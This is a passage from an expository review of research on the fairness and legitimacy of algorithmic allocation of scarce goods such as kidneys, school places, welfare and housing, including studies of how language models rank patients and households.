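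A specific reason is also more useful under some allocation rules than others. A household refused a grant can use it to dispute a mistake about its roof, but a child who misses a school place can learn only that a better lottery number would have been enough.

### Human review

Many people expect a human reviewer to catch a computer's mistakes and notice unusual circumstances. European data protection law lists human intervention among the safeguards for people subject to fully automated decisions. Experiments have had mixed results on whether human review makes a decision seem fairer.

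| Study | Case | Effect of adding a person |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | Qualification test for online workers | None found |
| Yurrita Semperena and colleagues, 2023 | Loan applications | None found |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023 | Policing, school admissions, refugee placement | Fairer, especially with more human involvement |
| Yurrita and colleagues, 2025 | Illegal holiday rentals | Decision-maker seems more able and benevolent |

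The role of the reviewer may explain part of the disagreement. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 267 people, a person stepped in only when the AI was unsure. In Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach's vignettes, people rated machine predictions with heavy human involvement as the fairest procedure, above unaided human judgement, and full automation as the least fair. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI working with a person to an AI alone, using 223 participants. It traced the link between the type of decision-maker and perceived fairness to how able and honest the decision-maker seemed. But the reviewers in Wang and colleagues' study considered every case and still made no difference, so the degree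 of involvement can't be the whole explanation.

Human reviewers often have little opportunity to correct errors. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. If the computer was wrong about just one person in ten, the clerks would have corrected fewer than 6 per cent of its mistakes, even if every change they made was right. Lack of time and fear of supervisors discouraged them from making changes. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

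Reviewers do better when they have information the algorithm lacks. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. The Dutch officials who checked childcare claims did not know why the model had flagged a family, so they had much less information for judging whether the flag was right.

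People may defer to a computer about as much as to any other adviser. In three Dutch experiments published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, people followed an algorithm's advice about as often as a human expert's. In one of them, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. Civil servants questioned soon after the childcare scandal did not show this tendency, perhaps because it had made them wary.

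### Appeals

An appeal lets people who are turned down state their case and lets the agency correct its mistakes. In Yurrita Semperena and colleagues' loan experiment, the procedure seemed fairer when the decision could be contested, but human oversight did not make it seem fairer.

Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asked who would use that chance. They gave 5,000 Americans two stories. In one, an employer turned down a well-qualified applicant. In the other, a state agency flagged an eligible person's claim for unemployment benefit as possible fraud and wrongly refused it. The decision-maker in each story was either an AI algorithm or a group of officials, assigned at random. Participants who thought the process unfair then said how likely they would be to act if it happened to them. They could give more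 than one answer.

| | Job: AI | Job: people | Benefit: AI | Benefit: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the process unfair | 65% | 23% | 70% | 42% |
| Of these, would complain or appeal | 49% | 46% | 87% | 80% |
| Of these, would join a class action | 48% | 42% | 61% | 56% |
| Of these, would take no action | 57% | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| Of all participants, thought it unfair and would complain or appeal | 32% | 11% | 61% | 33% |

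Treyger and colleagues conclude that people are no less willing to challenge an algorithm's decision than a person's, and slightly more willing in some respects. Their comparison excludes everyone who thought the process was fair, and far more people thought so when humans had decided. The last row of the table includes them by multiplying the first two rows. By that measure, the AI's benefit decision would draw nearly twice as many complaints as the same decision by officials, and its hiring decision about three times as many.

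In the hiring story, the share of white participants who called the process unfair was 45 percentage points higher when an AI ran it than when people did. Among Hispanic and non-white participants, the gap was 37 points. Women were more likely than men to call either process unfair. Participants complained of inaccuracy and lack of transparency more often when the story involved AI, but were hardly more likely to suspect bias.

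The benefit story always came second, and people who had already read about an AI rejecting the job applicant judged the second AI more harshly (74 per cent called it unfair, against 65 per cent of those who had first read about human recruiters). Saying that one would appeal also takes no effort, while a real appeal takes time, paperwork and some confidence of success. In interviews with Yurrita, people who had rented out their homes said they would want help understanding and contesting a decision, and to be told clearly who was responsible. An appeal can also succeed without improving the system. Robodebt claimants won individual cases, but the method stayed in place.

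### Whether fair treatment reconciles people to losing

These results contradict Tyler's claim if it means that a fair procedure makes losers nearly as content as winners. Winning mattered far more than explanation in the German experiment, and some white parents in Charlotte left the district even though the lottery involved no favouritism.

There is better evidence for a more modest version of the claim, that losers accept a loss more readily after a fair procedure than after an unfair one. In Niger, where real money was at stake, people who got nothing were 14 percentage points more likely to want the same method again if a food-shortage formula had chosen the recipients than if a committee had. Kizilcec's students responded similarly to an explanation. In American lawsuits that Allan Lind and colleagues studied in 1993, litigants who thought the arbitration was fair were more likely to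 accept the award instead of going to trial, although that study has the correlational weakness described above.

Neither the German experiment nor the Charlotte lottery tests this modest claim well. Esch and colleagues changed what people read about the procedure, but everyone entered preferences the same way and nobody had a hearing. Charlotte had no comparison group of parents who lost under an unfair system. Its lottery was also only partly fair in Tyler's sense, since it was neutral but never told parents why their child did or didn't get in.

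### Rules that favour a group

People also judge a rule by whom it favours. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one about choosing job applicants for interview and one about releasing defendants on bail. Depending on the version, the algorithm favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured historically privileged ones or treated all groups alike when people had similar records. A control version did not mention groups.

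In both experiments, participants on average rated the algorithm that treated groups alike above those that favoured marginalised or privileged groups, and they viewed it favourably whatever their politics or race. In the hiring experiment, they rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups above the one that favoured privileged groups. Liberals thought favouring marginalised groups was as good as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it was as bad as favouring privileged groups. In the bail experiment, participants overall rated these two algorithms about equally badly, but opinion differed by race, with non-white participants rating the one that favoured marginalised groups as highly as the one that treated groups alike. The type of algorithm accounted for roughly 14 to 24 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the differences by politics and race accounted for only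 2 or 3 per cent. Telling participants beforehand that hiring or bail decisions had been unjust to some groups had no detectable effect.

Hiring resembles a school match or an organ list more closely than bail does, because interviewing one applicant can reduce another's chances, while releasing one defendant doesn't affect the next. Grants with a fixed budget are also competitive. But the vignettes didn't name the groups, and 82 per cent of participants mentioned racial minorities when asked who was marginalised. School systems often give priority by income or address instead. Charlotte's lottery, for example, favoured poorer pupils who applied to schools where fewer than half the pupils were poor. Americans may judge such a priority less harshly than one based on race. The decisions also didn't affect the participants themselves, and a parent whose child loses a place because of the priority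 would probably be less accepting of it.

*Utility on the Brain* (Kandul, Hertwig and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) examines a closer case, an employment agency with too few job-coaching places. Some participants used a framework that stated the benefit assumed for each group and raised the question of who deserved help. They chose different measures of fairness from participants without that guidance. So people's views on fairness between groups can change when they have to think through who gains, even though a warning about past injustice did not change the views of Lima and colleagues' participants.

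## What AI models learn about who should get a kidney

Freedman and colleagues broke ties between equally large sets of kidney swaps using weights that came from the public instead of a committee. They showed people pairs of patients and estimated from the choices how much people valued each kind of patient.

### From paired choices to weights

The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, which facts about a patient a kidney policy should consider and which it should ignore. Age was the most common answer for what should count (80 mentions, against 10 for ignoring it), though the question had given it as an example. Health problems that people think patients can control, such as those caused by drinking, came second, and other health problems came third.

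Another 289 people then chose between eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches, turned the choices into scores. It assumes that people choose patient *i* over patient *j* with probability

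*p*(*i*) / (*p*(*i*) + *p*(*j*)),

where *p* is a patient's score. The researchers fixed the top score at 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Share of pairings won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
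| 70 | Heavy | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The model predicts that about 81 per cent of people would choose the first patient over the second, since 1 / 1.236 = 0.81. The score reflects how many people would make that choice, not how strongly they feel about it, so it does not show that people think saving the first patient is four times as important.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had about the same chance without the scores, but using them made the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as likely to find a match as the lowest-scoring ones. Almost all of this difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient, who already had the poorest chances.

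The sizes of the scores hardly mattered, so the public had in effect supplied a ranking. When the researchers replaced the scores with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, keeping the order, the results were almost the same.

Freedman and colleagues call this a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange without consulting doctors, patients and donors. Age discrimination law, which led American officials to drop matching by age, could also be an obstacle, since these scores put 30-year-olds ahead of otherwise identical 70-year-olds.

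### Averages and minorities

When two patients are compared, a single set of scores always favours the same one, even if some people chose the other. A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), used the same survey to estimate how widely people's priorities varied. Each time a patient-donor pair joined the simulated exchange, the software drew a set of priorities at random from this range and used it to value the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. These priorities represented the views of the people surveyed, not the donor's own.

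She measured success by each recipient's rank, from 1 (best) to 8, in the priority order drawn for that donor. The typical average rank was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no scores. All three methods matched about 62 per cent of patients.

Part of the improvement comes from the test itself, because Freedman judged the method by the same draws it was designed to satisfy. A better argument for the method is that it sometimes lets minority views decide who gets a kidney, whereas the single set of scores never does. But two identical patients can get different treatment because of a draw that neither of them sees. A hospital would have to tell patients that it was using a kind of lottery, and people tend to avoid lotteries when they can see them.

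### What the weights leave out

Learning weights from choices assumes that people decide roughly as the formula does. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* by interviewing 20 Americans about their reasons as they chose between imaginary kidney patients.

Many earlier studies used a linear model, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results. Some interviewees similarly gave patients points. But half of them used cut-offs or other adjustments that a linear model can't represent. One saw little difference between a patient with one child and one with two, because a child would lose a parent either way. A linear model has to count the second child as much as the first. Elster found the same fault in additive scores for layoffs.

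Some participants also weighed a fact differently depending on other facts. One gave more weight to years on the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar. Another thought a patient's children mattered only if they were young. A linear model, by contrast, assigns one fixed value to each year of waiting and another to each child.

Two people can also make the same choice for different reasons. Some interviewees gave heavy drinkers lower priority because the drinkers might damage the new kidney, and others because they blamed the drinkers for their illness. Both views produce a negative weight on drinking in a model fitted only to the choices. But if a patient has been sober for years, the first reason largely disappears and the second may not, so the model could get that case wrong.

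If-then rules can handle cut-offs, but each person's choices would need a different set, perhaps with an impractical number of rules. More flexible models, such as neural networks, might predict choices better, but it is hard to check whether their predictions are based on acceptable reasons.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) modeled how each person in two groups, of 15 and 40 people, made choices about who should get a kidney. These more realistic models predicted the choices at least as accurately as the standard methods they were compared with. However, the patients differed in only four ways, and a model can predict people's choices without capturing their reasons.

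Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea that a computer would spare people the guilt of choosing, while others feared this loss of human feeling.

### People who change their answers

Choices about imaginary patients are also unstable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this by asking a small group the same kidney questions over ten sessions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including the same six pairs shown twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

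People who answered less consistently were harder to predict. When the researchers fitted a model to each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people than for the 147 most consistent. For the least consistent people, the errors also tended to grow over time.

Random inconsistency does less damage to a ranking that pools many people's answers. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer patient X to patient Y, but everyone gives the opposite answer 15 per cent of the time. The share choosing X is then 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64. The majority shrinks, but X still comes first, and the order was what mattered in Freedman and colleagues' simulations.

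Pooling does not help if people have changed their minds. In Keswani and colleagues' study, many of the more consistent people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. An allocator should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow considered ones, but choices alone don't show which is which. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes questioning people repeatedly to find their settled views, which helps with passing moods but doesn't separate these two kinds of change. Asking for reasons would help more. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinions while explaining them. One of them had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then decided that it was a sign of quality of life.

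### Prejudiced majorities

The public may also have prejudices that an allocator should not copy. Freedman and colleagues tried to avoid this by showing people only facts that most of them considered relevant. Participants did not see patients' race, so they could not favour patients on that basis. Almost all of the interviewees also said, unprompted, that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count.

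This is a good defence against prejudices that people disown, but other facts can still stand in for race, as they did for nationality in Amsterdam's fraud model. This defence does nothing about prejudices that people are happy to defend. In the first survey, nine people wanted a patient's criminal record to count and four did not. The researchers left it out only because few people had mentioned it. Some interviewees opposed using it because they thought the existing system already treated some groups unfairly.

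Using the scores only to break ties limits the harm, because prejudice in them can't reduce the number of transplants, but it can still deprive a particular patient of a kidney. It would be safer for a public body to decide which criteria to allow before asking people to weigh them, much as the law set limits on the consultation about American kidney rules.

### Asking a chatbot

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text, so their priorities for kidney patients don't come from surveys on the subject. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave the dilemmas from earlier studies to nine of these models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models usually agreed with most people, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker.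 They disagreed more about children and other dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred patients with fewer dependants.

The models differed most from people when they had to trade one value against another. Most people gave more weight to a patient's age than to their drinking, while many models did the reverse. DeepSeek's two models always chose the younger patient, but people would sometimes choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. In cases that divided people, the models gave more weight to the years of life gained and to the hours a patient could work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. They were also less likely than people to overlook a patient's crimes because the patient had children.

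The models' answers were far more uniform than people's. About 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for the models. When given the option of flipping a coin, people chose it much more often than the models did. Some models' choices also depended on how the question was set out. Describing the second patient first changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in 36 per cent of cases but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

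The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples. They trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more decisions from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent, but a simple decision tree fitted to the same data reached 78 per cent. The models' input described the patients but not the person choosing between them, so when two people disagreed about the same pair, the models could not have predicted both choices correctly.

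Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip a coin in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had.

### Newer models that prefer chance

Tests of newer models gave a different result. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations, some with extended reasoning, on cases where one patient had a habit such as smoking or heavy drinking that may have contributed to the kidney failure and the other did not. People and models agreed that patients were responsible for such habits, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5.

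People and models disagreed about whether a patient's habit should decide who gets the kidney. In an earlier study of people's views, 67.6 per cent gave it to the patient without the habit. Models using extended reasoning did so 9.4 per cent of the time, and the others 24.7 per cent. Most models chose at random nearly every time. The models also rated deciding by habit as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9). In most of the written reasoning that the researchers checked, models that had called a patient highly responsible acknowledged this but set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

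The models also favoured the patient without the habit less when the other patient could not have known the risk, while people's answers hardly changed. Without extended reasoning, the models' preference for the patient without the habit fell from 37.4 per cent when the other patient knew the danger to 12.6 per cent when that patient could not have known.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier coin-flip results to their cases, in which the patients were identical apart from the habit. Changing the wording of the random option made no difference. But the models were also newer, which may explain some of the contrast.

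American kidney rules give no points for healthy living, so on this question the models are closer to official policy than most people are. Training them to match the public's choices would move them away from that policy, so it would be a mistake to treat the gap between the models and the public as an error to correct.

A language model can also use facts that a designer would leave out of a formula. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* audited 30,618 decisions about scarce medical care in general, in which a GPT-5 chat model chose between patients with the same need and expected benefit. The model had an estimated 81 per cent chance of choosing an Indigenous patient over a white one, and a 31 per cent chance of choosing someone with a high-status job over an hourly worker. Researchers often find the opposite favouritism in hospitals, but the model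 still let race affect who gets care, which almost all of the kidney interviewees had ruled out.

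## Whether public acceptance makes an allocation system legitimate

Most people think a patient's habits should count in kidney allocation, but the American rules don't consider them. Whether the rules should follow public opinion depends on what gives an allocation system the right to decide. Philosophers and sociologists have traced that right to good results, fair procedure backed by reasons, participation, and people's belief that the system has this right.

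### Where a right to decide might come from

David Hume and Jeremy Bentham justified governments by the good they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a more exact version of this view by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He held that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a transplant surgeon has reason to get organs to the patients who need them most, but she cannot compare patients across the country, so she may do better to follow the national ranking. Philosophy News names Matthias Brinkmann as a current defender of a results-based theory.

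If legitimacy depends only on outcomes, a score that no patient could understand or influence might still be legitimate because it saved enough lives. The philosopher John Danaher objects in *The Threat of Algocracy* that judging a court only by the accuracy of its verdicts could justify mistreating witnesses to get better evidence. He thinks both outcomes and procedure matter, since judging by procedure alone could justify a process that treats people with respect but predictably harms them.

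Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what power is for, how the powerful use it, and who has the right to use it. Good results answer only the first question. To use power properly, officials must follow rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, let people see and answer the evidence against them, and face removal if they fail. Only those whom the community has democratically authorised have the right to use it.

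Lazar argues that these standards require publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials are meeting them. He imagines a town whose computer secretly picks 100 litter wardens and keeps no record. None of the wardens can prove their authority, so he concludes that the town has failed to give them any. He thinks officials owe explanations to the person they turned down, but mainly to the whole community, because it authorised them. By this reasoning, even Australians who never claimed a benefit had grounds to object that officials running Robodebt were using a rule without legal authority.

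Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought laws were legitimate only if citizens took an active part in justifying them, and many democratic theorists now ask that everyone have an equal chance to take part or to influence the decision. The American kidney consultation came closer to this than most allocation systems do. Das describes a more automated form of participation, in which stakeholders build computer models of their views and the models vote on a policy. But participation does not guarantee a decent rule. The members of the Seattle committee that chose dialysis patients by their social worth participated fully, but the patients they rejected had no say.

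The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate if people believe in its authority, whether because it has existed for a long time, because they have faith in its leaders or because they trust its legality. He wanted to explain why people obey, not to judge whether they should. Fossen's *Taking Stances, Contesting Commitments* quotes Weber's remark that every system of rule tries to encourage belief in its own legitimacy. If rulers work to produce this belief, its presence is weak evidence that they deserve it.

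David Beetham took a middle position, that power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. For example, Americans who expect organs to go to patients in order of rank might be content with the transplant system only because they don't know that organisations skip the list. Weber would count their contentment as legitimacy, but Beetham could say that the skipping was illegitimate by their own standards.

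### Decisions that people cannot follow

Danaher fears that governments will adopt algorithms for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and end up with decisions that people cannot understand. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He calls a system organised around algorithms an "algocracy".

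Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know the purpose is to save space and time, but they cannot find anything unless the computer gives them a route. Danaher thinks citizens need more than this kind of general knowledge about, say, a system for catching tax evaders. They need not follow every detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses.

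If legitimacy depends on whether people can scrutinize the rule, school matches do fairly well. Few parents could prove that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, but New York publishes its priorities, and a parent can work out roughly where a child stands in line. A model that scores poverty from thousands of features of phone use does much worse. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, but the government hid the legal advice against it. People can scrutinize even a simple rule only if officials disclose it and its legal basis.

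Danaher does not want governments to abandon algorithms, because they may bring better results and less bias. But he doubts that human review solves the problem. If nobody can interpret a model, the reviewer has nothing to check. If only specialists can interpret it, judges and citizens must take the specialists' word, which replaces rule by algorithms with rule by experts.

Some people reply that accuracy matters more than explanation, since a patient would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that medicine has three advantages that many uses of power lack: trials can measure whether the drug works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Allocation often lacks at least one of these. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a liver that went to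 someone else, and a benefit agency trying to cut spending has different goals from its claimants.

### What acceptance can show

Public acceptance would matter most if consent were the source of legitimacy, as John Locke thought. Hume objected that most states began in violence, not agreement. Lazar compares democratic authorisation to consent, and points out that consent has little value if people do not know what they are agreeing to. People must also be able to withdraw it. Public acceptance of an allocation system often does not meet these conditions.

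People sometimes accept a system because they don't know how it works in practice. Patients kept joining the American transplant waiting list while organ procurement organisations were skipping people on it, and most had little chance of knowing this until the press exposed it.

Some people use an allocation system because they have no alternative. South Africans who need the relief grant can get it only by passing the automated bank checks, so their applications do not show that they approve of the checks.

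People may also accept a system because it does not affect them. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would tolerate less accurate welfare decisions in return for faster ones. The public generally accepted a modest loss of accuracy, but benefit claimants were less willing to accept AI. Claimants are a minority, so average support mostly reflects the views of everyone else. For example, if 10 per cent of the population claims benefits, and 40 per cent of claimants and 70 per cent of other people accept a system, overall support is 67 per cent.

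Asking the majority to imagine being a claimant does not seem to help them understand what claimants want. In an earlier version of the study, Dong (2024) reports that claimants had some insight into non-claimants' preferences, but non-claimants had none into claimants' preferences. According to idw, a science news service, these misjudgements persisted, especially among non-claimants, even when the British participants could earn a bonus for guessing the other group's opinion well. This fits the American tutoring survey, where parents with less education were more likely to turn against a biased model than parents with degrees.

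Resistance can also be a misleading sign of whether a system is legitimate. In Charlotte, white pupils who lost the school lottery were more likely than winners to leave the district's schools. A random number decided who won within each priority group, so the difference shows how people reacted to losing and is not evidence that the lottery treated them unfairly. Their parents may have had good reason to complain about the shortage of popular schools, but the lottery did not cause that shortage.

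Acceptance is better evidence of legitimacy when it comes from people who lost out, knew how the rule worked and could safely object. The villagers in Niger who got no money come fairly close to meeting these conditions, and most of them wanted the programme to keep its method. Even acceptance of this kind does not prove that a method was right, since people can be content with a rule that treats a minority badly.

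A results-based view can also count public acceptance as one of the results. Das notes that organ systems commonly put sicker patients first, although transplanting healthier patients earlier might do more good overall. If sicker patients did not come first, people would fear being abandoned, and society treats that fear as a harm. A loss of trust can also reduce organ donations.

### Why better prediction does not settle the matter

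If legitimacy rested on results alone, a government might hope to earn it by predicting need more accurately. *The Accuracy Trap*, by Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), gives a reason for doubt. They model a programme that ranks people by a risk score and serves everyone above a cut-off, *t*. There are two groups, A and B, and true risk follows a bell curve in each, with the same spread but a higher average in A. The gap between the averages is Δ. The programme cannot see a person's true risk, *Z*, so it uses a score:

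*Y* = ρ × *Z* + √(1 − ρ²) × *ε*

Here *ε* is random noise, and ρ measures how well the score ranks people, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect ranking). *D* is the chance that a member of A gets served, divided by the chance for a member of B.

The average score in each group is ρ times its average risk, so the groups' average scores differ by ρΔ. If few people can be served, *t* is far out in the tail of both curves, where a group's share above the cut-off depends mainly on the height of its curve at *t*. That height is proportional to exp(−(*t* − average score)²/2). Dividing A's height by B's cancels the *t*² terms and leaves exp(*t*ρΔ), times a factor that does not depend on *t*. Therefore, as places become very scarce:

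*D* ∝ exp(*t* · ρ · Δ)

Greater scarcity raises *t*, and better prediction raises ρ. Because the two are multiplied, an improvement in accuracy that hardly matters when half the applicants get help can matter a great deal when one in a hundred does. In Moon and colleagues' simulation, the average risk is 0.8 in group A and 0.3 in group B. For these groups, the model gives the following values of *D*.

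| Share of people served | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

If a system serves 5 per cent of people and ranks them perfectly, it helps 7.4 per cent of group A and 2.6 per cent of group B. Moon and colleagues describe noise in the score as an accidental buffer, because an imprecise score lets in some members of B whom a precise one would exclude.

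It is less clear that this is a trap. Group A is at higher risk by assumption, so a perfect ranking serves more of its members. In the same model, when 5 per cent of people are served, those who get help have an average risk 2.1 points above the population's if the ranking is perfect, but only 0.4 points above it if ρ is 0.2. Noise in the ranking helps group B by sending help to people who need it less.

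The formula is more troubling if the score measures something other than need. Moon and colleagues used records from a Toronto child welfare agency and defined a family's risk as the share of its case notes that a language model judged not to show progress towards the agency's goals. Selecting the top 5 per cent picked 9.1 per cent of the families served by inner-city teams and 3.2 per cent of the others. Measuring the share of such notes more precisely would widen the gap whether or not the share reflects danger to children. In American cancer records, Black patients had a higher predicted risk of death, and the same cut-off picked 8.8 per cent of them and 4.5 per cent of white patients. That gap would favour the group in more danger if the selected patients received faster treatment. A programme that allocated a burden, such as fraud investigations, would instead harm the high-scoring group.

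These tests are limited because the researchers lowered accuracy by adding random noise to existing scores, which shrinks almost any gap, rather than following an agency whose predictions had improved. The formula also assumes that the score is equally accurate for both groups. Moon and colleagues expect larger gaps where the score is less accurate for the lower-scoring group, for example because that group's records are thinner.

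They suggest that agencies report how *D* would change if budgets fell. Agencies could also put everyone above a certain score into one band and draw lots within it, or increase the supply. Banding narrows the gap but gives up some information about need. How much to give up is a political choice, even with a more accurate model.

The order in which a programme serves groups can also create gaps, even when the programme uses no prediction. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two rules. Under a hierarchical rule, the programme serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, and people in the category where places run out have equal chances. Under a weighted rule, each category gets a fixed share of the places. If a category of *n* people has a share *w* of *B* places, each person's chance is *wB*/*n*, up to 1.

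Researchers applied two housing rules to the shelter population of a large North American city in October 2024. They supposed that the city could house only 5 per cent of these people, or 468. One rule puts families first, and the other gives families 70 per cent of the places and single adults 30 per cent. Neither rule uses refugee status, but refugees are more likely to be in families. Under the first rule, families get all 468 places, and 5.5 per cent of refugees get housing, compared with 4.4 per cent of other people. This makes refugees 26 per cent more likely to get housing. Under the second rule, they are 13 per cent more likely.

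An official may see a gap of about one percentage point and think it unimportant, while a person who is not a refugee looks at the same result and sees that refugees have a 26 per cent better chance. The weighted rule halves the relative gap, but it gives single adults about 140 places that would otherwise have gone to families. Choosing between the rules means deciding how much stronger a family's claim is. Better data on who will stay homeless would inform that decision but not settle it.

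### What changes when a learned system allocates

A learned system, such as a predictive model or a language model, takes its criteria from data. Patients could read the weights proposed for the American kidney rules and object to them, but there may be no such list for a language model.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rank homeless households in St. Louis by comparing them in pairs, based on questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. When the same model ranked the same group twice, the correlation between its rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The rankings also had almost no correlation with the official vulnerability scores. The criteria changed between runs. For families, living in a car had a slight effect in one direction in one model's first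 ranking and a stronger effect in the opposite direction in its second. Unanswered questions were often among the strongest influences, although nobody had decided they should be.

To protect confidential data, Pokharel and colleagues ran this test only on two small models, which are now old. In another test, larger models mostly gave the same answer when asked ten times about the same pair of households, though different models favoured different kinds of household. The official scores are also a doubtful standard, because critics have found them biased and they helped predict who got intensive housing only among single adults. Current models may be far more consistent, but a consistent model can still use criteria that nobody chose.

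Publishing the code, as New York does for its lottery numbers, would not reveal the criteria a model has learned. Leaving out nationality did not prevent bias in Amsterdam's fraud model. The city's trial was more useful, because officials could compare error rates between groups without knowing why the model flagged anyone. Lazar thinks officials can also explain which data trained a model, what it is meant to predict, who approved it, and whether small changes in the input would reverse its decisions. A stricter safeguard is to use the model only to extract facts from documents and to rank people with a written point score. The score's weights would then be open to debate, though the model could still misread the documents.

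A learned system can also repeat one error in many offices, whereas caseworkers' mistakes and prejudices differ from person to person. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. If the head of the company told engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, the change could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, no single person could have done this without going through legislatures or courts.

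Automation can spread errors without AI, as Robodebt did with a fixed rule. Individual appeals do not stop such errors, because each one corrects a single case. Human review helps if reviewers have information that the model lacks and feel free to act on it, which Polish job centre clerks often did not. Class actions and public rulings work better because they can end a practice for everybody, though in Australia they came after years of harm. A trial in one city before wider use can catch errors earlier. A shared system also has the advantage that a single correction applies everywhere.

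Retraining can change a model's rules without anyone voting on them. The American transplant network keeps a public log of amendments, so patients can see when a weight has changed. If a supplier retrains a model on newer data, two people with the same facts may get different answers a month apart, and the supplier may not know which criteria have shifted. Testing once is not enough, since the bias that Amsterdam's developers had reduced came back in another form during the pilot. A ten-year consultation, like the one for the kidney reform, would be too slow to keep up with retraining. An agency could keep one version for a fixed period, test every replacement on the same past cases, and publish which decisions would change. This would give learned systems a public record like the transplant network's, but somebody with authority would still have to approve the changes.

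Finally, people may have fewer places to go for a second decision when offices share a model. Suppose three offices each wrongly turn away 10 per cent of eligible people. If their mistakes are unrelated, one eligible person in 1,000 is turned away by all three. If all three use the same model and the same records, it could be 100 in 1,000. Amsterdam's single lottery number for all schools had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because a student with a bad number had it at every school.

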